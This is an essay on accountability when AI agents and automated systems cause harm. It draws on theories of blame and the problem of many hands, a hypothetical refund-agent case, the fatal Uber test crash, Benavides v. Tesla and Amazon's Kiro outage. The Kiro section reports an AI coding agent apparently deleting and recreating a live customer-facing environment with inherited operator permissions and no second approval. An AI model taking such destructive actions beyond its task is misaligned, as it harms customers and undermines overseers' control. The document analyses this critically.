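# Who answers when many AI agents fail together: individual blame, its political uses and workable accountability

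## What accountability requires when many agents do the work

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with software tools towards a goal, without a person approving each step. It may search a database, run code, send messages or move money. Companies now run several agents on one job, with one agent handing out work to the rest and a few employees overseeing them all. If the result does harm, the log may hold hundreds of machine steps, but there are far fewer human choices behind them, such as what goal to set, which systems to let the agents use and how many people to pay to check the work.

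When many AI agents cause harm together, somebody has to answer for it, and it is often unclear who. Political scientists studied a version of this problem in government departments decades before anyone could delegate such work to AI agents, and philosophers of computing took it up in the 1990s. Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI agents comes from these two groups.

### How several agents share one job

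In a typical arrangement, a person gives a goal to an orchestrating agent, which divides the work among sub-agents. The sub-agents often inherit the orchestrating agent's permissions, so an agent that only needs to look something up may have a login that can also spend money. A reviewing agent checks the output against a rule or record, and a person approves the result. The delegation chain is the path the task and its permissions take from the person to the orchestrating agent and then to the other agents.

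Parts of that chain may lie outside the company. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points to plug-ins and external programming interfaces, whose varied roles make it hard to settle who had the right to decide what. He expects the decision to be spread across several agents, the evidence of it to be scattered, and responsibility for it to become ambiguous. His argument is analytical, and he says the expected effect of longer delegation chains still needs testing.

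A hypothetical retailer automates its refunds, and its head of customer service wants every claim settled within a day. An orchestrating agent passes each claim to three sub-agents: one reads the customer's message, one looks up the order and any earlier refund, and one prepares the payment. They all use the same login, which allows payments of up to £500. A reviewing agent, built by an outside supplier, checks the claim against the order records. Then an employee sees a one-line summary and an approve button. She gets 400 of these in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she never takes a break.

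One day 90 of the 400 payments, averaging £150, go to customers who have already been refunded, and the company loses £13,500. The look-up agent and the reviewing agent both rely on order records that update only overnight. Refunds made that morning are missing from those records, so the reviewing agent passes every duplicate. The employee whose name is on every payment could find the earlier refunds in the payments ledger, but opening it takes about four minutes a claim. Checking all 400 would take about 26 hours and 40 minutes, and she could check only about 120 in a shift.

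Some reviewers have had much less than seventy-two seconds. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes Patriot missile operators who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with inadequate training and displays that were confusing and often incorrect. In such cases an approval log is weak evidence that anybody made a judgement. Solozobov argues that, in human review generally, a record of an override does not show whether the override was substantive or ceremonial.

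### What it means to be accountable

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Research on algorithms has drawn heavily on a narrow definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens devised in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to work out whether European Union bodies were accountable. In his definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. For the refund system, the forum might be the retailer's board.

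Bovens's definition of accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none follow. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is only providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress for people even though they cannot formally punish anyone. Cranefield and Oren list remedies besides punishment, including correcting the error, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur.

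Transparency also falls short of accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it. The retailer may keep a perfect log of every agent's steps, which would be useful to a forum. But nobody is accountable for the 90 payments in Bovens's sense until some person or body has to explain the log to someone who can ask follow-up questions and act on the answers.

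Everyday talk of "responsibility" confuses accountability with causal responsibility, blame and liability. Causal responsibility means only having contributed to an outcome, as the employee did, and so did the customers who claimed twice. Blame adds a judgement of fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining it as causation combined with faulty action. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment for harm. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may hold someone accountable or liable who did not directly cause the harm, because that person can afford to pay, can explain what happened or sits at the top of the hierarchy. The head of customer service may therefore owe the board an explanation even if she made no mistake.

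Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, make similar distinctions for software, in terms suited to formal measures of responsibility. In their example, two driverless cars collide at a crossing. Both are responsible because either could have stopped, but a car is blameworthy only if it also had the knowledge to avoid the crash. They use "accountable" more narrowly than Bovens does, for an agent that was assigned a task, could have done it and did not. Bovens's sense is more useful for disputes between people because it includes the party entitled to ask for an explanation.

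### Four accounts of how responsibility gets lost

The oldest of these ideas is the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual answers, hierarchical and collective responsibility, distorted the notion of responsibility. Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in a 1996 essay, which Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, revisit in their paper. She added that the most visible causes of a software failure often lie far from where people made the decisions. Separate teams write separate modules, the modules depend on other companies' software, and the fault may be in the hardware.

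The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one of these alone might not have been fatal. One operator testified that she had got used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so missed the sign of an overdose. She was in much the same position as the employee with 400 approvals.

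In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias makes the stronger claim that neither the maker nor the operator can justly be held responsible for the behaviour of a machine that learns by changing its own rules while running. He argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do. He imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own parameters since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

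Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This moves attention from the lift's behaviour that morning to the decision to put it in the building. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produce gaps in culpability without any machine learning. They take the problem seriously, since opaque systems make it harder to show that anyone foresaw or controlled the harm, but they reject the idea that it is wholly new or beyond repair. Matthias's argument applies only weakly to the refund example, because people needed to know that the order records update overnight, not to predict what an agent would do with a particular claim.

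Responsibility is misplaced when a human absorbs the blame for a system over which he or she had limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them, calls this person a moral crumple zone. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, the person running or watching the system when it fails. Elish allows that this can happen by accident or by intention, so the pattern alone does not prove that anyone planned it.

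In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an organisation that leaves nobody to blame. It delegates decisions to a rule book or standard procedures, so no individual can change the outcome or trace the mistake. When a passenger complains about a delayed flight, the airline clerk and two levels of managers each sincerely say that the computer will not allow a change. Davies ties accountability to the ability to change a decision, so a quick practical check is whether the person on the telephone can overrule the system. One company can be both an accountability sink for its customers and a crumple zone for its staff. The retailer's customers may find nobody able to help when the system wrongly refuses them, while its employee takes the blame when the system wrongly pays.

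### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

Thompson himself did not think many hands made individual responsibility hopeless. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he holds people in large organisations to the standard criteria: their act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying these criteria means examining people's excuses. For the refund system, it helps to set out who chose what.

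| Who | What they chose | What they knew | What they could change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | The goal: every claim settled in a day | That faster settlement leaves less time for checks | Could relax the deadline or suspend the system |
| Platform engineer | The permissions: one login for all agents, and no ledger access for the supplier | That the supplier had asked for the ledger because the records lag | Could grant the access or revoke the login |
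| Operations manager | The workload: 400 approvals for one person | The length of the shift and of a ledger check | Could add staff or cap the queue |
| Outside supplier | The check: a reviewing agent that reads the order records | That those records update overnight | Could warn the retailer or refuse to deliver, but could not open the ledger |
| Employee | Each approval | A one-line summary | Could reject a claim, but could not pause the queue |

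All five are causes of the loss. The employee might say that somebody else at her desk would have approved the payments if she had not. Thompson rejects this excuse because anyone else who might have sat there could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible. So she cannot avoid responsibility by denying that she was a cause of the loss.

Ignorance excuses her more than it excuses the operations manager. Thompson accepts a plea of ignorance only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. To hold an executive responsible, he does not require that the executive foresaw the particular mistake, only that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Although the manager could not have identified the 90 claims in advance, he could have divided 28,800 seconds by 400 and seen that the result, 72 seconds, was well short of four minutes.

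There is still a real argument for blaming the employee. In the driverless-car example, Yazdanpanah and colleagues call both cars blameworthy because either could have avoided the crash by stopping, whatever the other did. Just as a car that cannot see well can still stop, the employee could have rejected every claim she had no time to verify. How much this counts against her depends on what the company does to people who reject claims. On Thompson's account of compulsion, an official who says "I had no choice" usually means that someone else set the range of alternatives, and one has to ask which of them were realistically available. If her instructions were to reject when in doubt, and colleagues who did so came to no harm, then a fair share of the blame is hers. If her manager counts rejections against the target of 400, she is formally free to reject claims but can hardly do so in practice.

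Her power to reject claims also doesn't let her stop the system. If she spots the pattern, she can reject the duplicates she recognises, but the agents will keep sending more. She lacks stop authority, the recognised power of a named role to halt a system without further permission. In this company, only the head of customer service, who is not watching the queue, has that authority.

These individual faults may not add up to the whole harm. Thompson grants this for oil spills and financial crises, where the damage is far greater than anything one person did. He would look at who designed a process, or failed to redesign it, when its flaws could foreseeably lead to harm. For the future, he would assign specific people to monitor the structure. At the retailer, that would mean having someone whose job includes noticing that the reviewing agent and the look-up agent read the same records.

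### Blame avoidance and its convenient targets

An organisation that has lost money or hurt someone rarely works through a table like the one above neutrally. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters respond more strongly to losses than to gains. His list of strategies included passing the buck and finding a scapegoat. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts methods of blame avoidance by how they work. Officials can manage the story after the event, arrange beforehand for someone else to hold formal responsibility, or adopt procedures that leave them no discretion to criticise. Handing decisions to software can serve the last two methods, whatever the reason for buying it.

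Blaming nobody can also be a political choice. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Thompson discusses, interviewed hundreds of people but declined to blame any individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson finds this reasoning understandable but thinks the choice has a serious drawback, because an analysis that neglects individual responsibility is a poor guide for later officials.

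When organisations that use AI agents do name a culprit, the nearest person is a convenient choice. She is the easiest to find because the log has her name next to the last click. Blaming her also spares the people who set her workload, and the company can offer to retrain or dismiss her as the remedy while leaving the queue at 400.

Blaming a "rogue" AI is also convenient because the AI cannot dispute the blame, which may benefit both the developer (which built the system) and the deployer (which put it to use). Nissenbaum called this using the computer as a scapegoat, and compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions. She also noted that the word "bug" makes an error sound like a natural hazard. Cooper and colleagues think the statistical errors of machine learning make that excuse more plausible than it was in 1996. Cranefield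 and Oren see a use for software agents that give accounts to one another, since an agent that expects to answer for a goal would devote more resources to it. That might make the agents work better together, but the retailer's board would still have no person to question about the overnight update.

A contract can make an outside supplier formally responsible even though the customer usually still writes the specification and controls access. Suppliers do make serious mistakes, however, and a customer may know very little about what it has bought. Suppliers can also shift blame to customers, as the software industry does when it disclaims responsibility in its terms of service, a habit Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability".

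Any of these targets may deserve blame in a particular case, and being convenient to blame doesn't settle whether they do. That depends on whether the party had the knowledge and control that the blame presupposes. Knowledge includes what the party should have known in its role. Control means being realistically able to act differently, which includes being able to stop a running system. These conditions apply only to blame, so a company that lacked knowledge or control can still fairly owe compensation or an explanation.

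In the refund case, the employee had a summary and 72 seconds, which left no time to check the ledger, so it makes little sense to blame her for missing the duplicates. The agents cannot bear blame. The supplier knew about the overnight update but could not open the ledger, so it is to blame for the gap in the check only if it failed to warn the retailer plainly. The platform engineer refused access to the ledger despite knowing why the supplier wanted it. The operations manager set the number at 400 even though he knew how long a check took.

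## The fatal Uber test drive and the prosecution of its operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Prosecutors later charged her and decided against charging the company. Only one automated system was driving, but the human work was divided much as in the refund example. Other people had decided what the software could do and how many staff would watch it, and one employee was supposed to catch whatever went wrong.

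The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The report draws on the car's sensor data and cameras, phone records and interviews. The NTSB does not assign blame or liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

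### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph on its second lap of a test route. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
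| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
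| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software registered an emergency but held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alarm sounded and software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The software normally used an object's past positions to predict where it was heading, but it discarded those positions each time the object's label changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. As the label changed, the software repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road.

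Uber's designers had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, even though the company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such crossings.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg and hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed mainly for a right turn at the next junction.

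The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's setup switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had its own reputation at stake, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard XC90 also either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

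### What Vasquez was looking at

A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly eleven of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or 34 per cent of that time. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and raised her eyes about one second before it. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

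The NTSB concluded that the operator's personal phone had distracted her. She had told investigators that this phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet logged no input from her at that time.

Her defence lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later gave another explanation in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors. They said that her personal phone lay on the passenger seat and that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to monitor a constant stream of messages.

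Her lawyers' account does not match what Vasquez first told investigators about the phones, and it was never tested at trial. The streaming records cannot settle the dispute on their own, because they show that the programme was playing, not that she was watching it. If her lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but for a reason her employer had given her, which would shift much of the blame to Uber.

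### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to log unusual events and mistakes by the software. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, with a tablet to make logging easier. This let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

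The tablet simplified the logging, but the remaining operator had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. Vasquez also no longer had a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or reminded her to put her phone away. She had begun training for the passenger-seat job and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

Uber had cameras in its cars that could show what operators were doing, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

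The unit running the tests had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite lacking experience in safety management.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

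The NTSB gave the factors no weights, and assigning fault was outside its remit, so its findings do not rank Vasquez as the most guilty. Yet when prosecutors announced the charge against her, DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) said the NTSB considered her failure the "main cause". The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle officials, all of which could change how companies tested such cars.

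The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He blamed automation complacency, or growing too comfortable with the system, both for Vasquez's phone use and for the Uber managers' decision to drop the second operator.

### Why a passive monitor is a weak safeguard

Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Operators had less reason to expect trouble after each uneventful trip.

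Research that the NTSB reviewed found the same problem in air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People were worse at detecting failures when a system failed rarely. Better software can therefore make a human monitor less reliable. The company may then need the monitor less often, but it should not assume she will be ready when it does.

Taking over from the software is also harder than ordinary driving, because an operator who sees someone in the road has to decide whether the car is about to brake on its own. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. An operator who waited to see what the software would do would have used up some of that time.

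Complacency explains why an operator's mind wanders better than it explains why she watches a television show. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency, but it also described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. Both descriptions can be right, because hours of watching a car drive itself make a phone more tempting, but an operator who has agreed not to use one still chooses whether to pick it up.

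### Why only Vasquez faced charges

The crash happened in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, they passed the charging decision to Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a letter of 4 March 2019 (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had done nothing criminal or thought a case would be too hard to prove.

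Polk sent the case back to Maricopa and recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. With Uber out of the case, the inquiry had narrowed to Vasquez's conduct.

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted the operator on one count of negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty at her arraignment on 15 September 2020, and the court released her with an ankle monitor, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Grand Jury Indicts Backup Driver In Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* (2020). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The offence was an undesignated felony. It could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles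 Levels*.

Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash, and the company settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme, according to Fortune (2019). But because of the settlement and the plea, no jury compared Vasquez's conduct with Uber's.

### How much of the blame was hers

The case for blaming Vasquez is much stronger than the case against the employee with 400 refunds to approve, who had no time to check the ledger. Vasquez had an unobstructed view of the road and at least three weeks of training, and she could have taken control immediately by pressing the brake. Uber banned operators from using their phones and could fire them for it. Her main job was to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

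Uber could defend itself on grounds other than the operator's rule-breaking. It had trained her, it had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's braking, and a test programme exists partly because the software still makes mistakes. The NTSB accepted that suppressing some emergency braking may be reasonable in a developmental system, because a car that brakes hard for imaginary hazards is also dangerous.

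Each of these choices made the operator more important, but Uber did little to make sure that she was watching. By February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. By Thompson's standard for executives, those violations were enough warning, even though nobody could have predicted that Vasquez would look down at that moment.

Uber also had alternatives, and it adopted several when it resumed public testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to rank the braking commands, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also stopped suppressing its own system's emergency braking.

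Changes made after a death do not prove that earlier managers were negligent, since hindsight makes some risks much easier to see. But Uber already knew about the safeguard of a second operator, which it had removed only months earlier, and it needed no new technology to review its own recordings.

Vasquez therefore only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She took the criminal blame for a system that other people had designed, but she had more control over the outcome than the term usually implies, and Uber's poor design does not justify her spending a third of the drive looking down. Her neglect does not reduce Uber's responsibility for relying on a safeguard it knew could fail. If the NTSB was right about the phone, the plea was a defensible outcome for her. The criminal process went no further up the company, and the public never learned why, both of which are harder to defend.

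### Dividing fault by percentage in Benavides v. Tesla

A criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, but in many civil cases a jury can divide the fault among several parties. *Benavides v. Tesla* is an example in which a distracted driver and an automated system both contributed to a crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. When his phone fell, he reached down for it, and the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at more than 60 mph before hitting a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, Electrek reports. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

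In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla was liable for its own share, about $42.6 million, but not for McGee's $86.4 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million.

The split of fault determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed. The rest was punitive damages for Tesla's own conduct, which the jury did not reduce to match the company's share of the fault. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), objects that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That objection is weak on its own, because a party can deserve punishment for what it did even if somebody else contributed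 more to the crash. The group also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, which is the real point in dispute.

The percentages are judgements. A car's data cannot show that Tesla's share was 33 per cent rather than 25 or 40, yet each percentage point was worth $1.29 million. Dividing the blame this way did allow the jury to recognise McGee's carelessness without treating it as a complete excuse for Tesla.

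Differences between the two crashes would affect any split of fault. McGee was driving his own car with a system that assisted him but left him responsible for the driving. Uber employed Vasquez to monitor an experimental system. A jury might have given her a larger share of fault than McGee because watching was her job, or a smaller one because her employer controlled the car, the staffing and the supervision. A civil split would not have protected her from prosecution, since the same conduct can lead to both civil and criminal cases.

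Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment against Tesla on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced briefs supporting Tesla. The coalition argues that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. If the court overturns only the punitive damages, Tesla will still owe the $42.6 million.

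## Amazon's Kiro outage and the claim of user error

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to a tool that shows how much they are spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Two months later the Financial Times reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and had followed changes by Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon builds, uses and sells. Amazon blamed user error and said the AI system's involvement was a coincidence. In the Uber case, by contrast, the system was plainly failing, and the question was whether its operator had neglected it.

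### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make some changes, and its chosen fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings on which the service ran. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

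On 20 February 2026, Amazon published a correction attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the fault was a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can use), and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, with or without AI, or by hand. Amazon's best-known phrases, "user error, not AI error" and an engineer with "broader permissions than expected", come from its statements to the Financial Times, which Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes.

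| Point | Financial Times account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system that customers use, in part of mainland China | One service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| Kiro's part | It deleted and recreated the environment | A coincidence |
| Permissions | The agent had the operator's permissions | The engineer's permissions were too broad |
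| Approval | No second person had to approve | Peer review became mandatory afterwards |
| Earlier incident | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, played a part in one | No second event affected AWS |

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon accepts that the engineer had too much access, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its correction. The account of the deletion therefore depends on the four unnamed people. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

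The unnamed employees have interests too. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes engineers unhappy that Amazon steered them towards Kiro when they preferred rival tools, and someone who dislikes Kiro may be quicker to blame it. But Amazon has the internal report, so it could have contradicted the story about the deletion if the story was wrong.

### How an agent inherits a person's permissions

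Access controls check whether a role allows a command, regardless of whether an engineer or an agent generated it. An agent that uses an engineer's role can therefore do everything the engineer is allowed to do, including things the engineer would never consider.

Companies often give engineers more access than any one task needs, because asking for new permissions before every repair would be slow. They rely on engineers to use that access with restraint. An engineer who can delete a live service knows that customers depend on it and that she would have to explain herself afterwards. An agent that inherits her role can delete the service without that restraint. Requiring a second approval or giving the agent its own, narrower permissions could have made up for some of the missing restraint.

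A role that is tolerable for an engineer can therefore be dangerous for an agent. Treating the agent as an extension of the operator was arguably part of the misconfiguration, and the Financial Times described this treatment as AWS's way of handling its AI tools, not one engineer's idea.

### Testing Amazon's argument

Amazon argues that the role had overly broad permissions, that any tool or person using it could have caused the same outage, and that Kiro asks before acting unless a user configures it otherwise. If all three claims are true, the AI's involvement looks incidental.

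The first claim is probably true, and the overly broad role may well have been a real cause, since a role without permission to delete the environment would have blocked the deletion. But this explanation is incomplete. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) quotes Lorin Hochstein, who observes that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. Amazon has not said how long the role had been too broad. If it had been that way for months without trouble, something else must have changed in December, and the agent's use of the role is an obvious candidate.

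An excess permission also doesn't show that the user made the mistake. In a large company, one team often grants permissions and another audits them. Amazon has not said who set up this role or who should have noticed the problem. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer broke the rules to widen his or her own access. But if an administrator granted the access and no audit caught it, the engineer's only mistake may have been trusting the tool. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, the live systems that customers use. That criticism applies to AWS's access policy whether or not AI was involved.

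The second premise depends on the word "could". A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but might not have done so as often. The expected number of wrongful deletions is the number of tasks people or agents perform with the role, multiplied by the chance of a wrongful deletion in each. If an engineer makes this mistake once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent makes it once in 2,000 and does four times as many repairs, the same permission leads to 20 times as many deletions by the agent. These numbers are invented, and the agent's real error rate might be lower than the engineer's, since tired engineers also delete things by mistake. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its correction gave no figures.

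Speed can also raise the risk, because a person entering commands one by one has more time to notice that something is wrong. Neither account says how fast Kiro worked, so it is unclear whether speed mattered here. If the unnamed sources are right, Kiro's choice to delete and rebuild the environment did matter. That can be a sensible way to repair an unused test system, but it is a drastic way to repair a live service. A tool that only carries out commands an engineer has picked can't fail in that way, so Amazon's comparison with a person acting by hand is better than its comparison with "any developer tool".

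As for the third premise, AWS told The Decoder that by default Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action". Kiro's documentation only partly supports this. *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which the agent can run commands "without asking for approval at each step". But according to *Privacy and security*, commands not on a recognised list need approval in both modes, although users can add commands to a trusted list. The documentation may have changed since December, and Amazon has not disclosed the engineer's settings. Amazon's label of user error is largely right if the engineer saw the deletion command and approved it, but much harder to defend if no prompt appeared.

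### The managers' part

Amazon's leaders also set a target for 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and they tracked adoption closely. The target increased the number of tasks that agents performed with whatever permissions their operators had. It did not require engineers to leave an agent unsupervised on a live system, and the engineer may have had every opportunity to watch it. But managers could have required a second approval before they pushed for wider use.

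Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that three employees linked Q Developer to the earlier incident. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". That is one anonymous opinion given after the event, but if it is right, Amazon's executives would be partly responsible by Thompson's standard. In *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, an Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the earlier incident happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. It could still have served as a warning, but the warning may not have reached the managers at AWS.

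### What each label protects

Blaming the outage on user error protects Kiro. As GeekWire notes, Amazon sells these agents to AWS customers, so stories about AI-caused outages are particularly unwelcome. AWS generates about 60 per cent of Amazon's operating profit. In August 2026, AWS launched Kiro Crew, which coordinates coding work around the clock, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026). A customer deciding whether to leave agents running overnight would want to know whether one had deleted a live service.

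Calling the outage "AI error" would protect the engineer, who could say that the tool chose the deletion. It would also help the managers, who could treat the outage as a defect for Kiro's developers to fix and leave the access policy and the usage target unchanged. But "user error" also suits the managers fairly well, since most people take "user" to mean the engineer. Neither label draws attention to the missing second approval.

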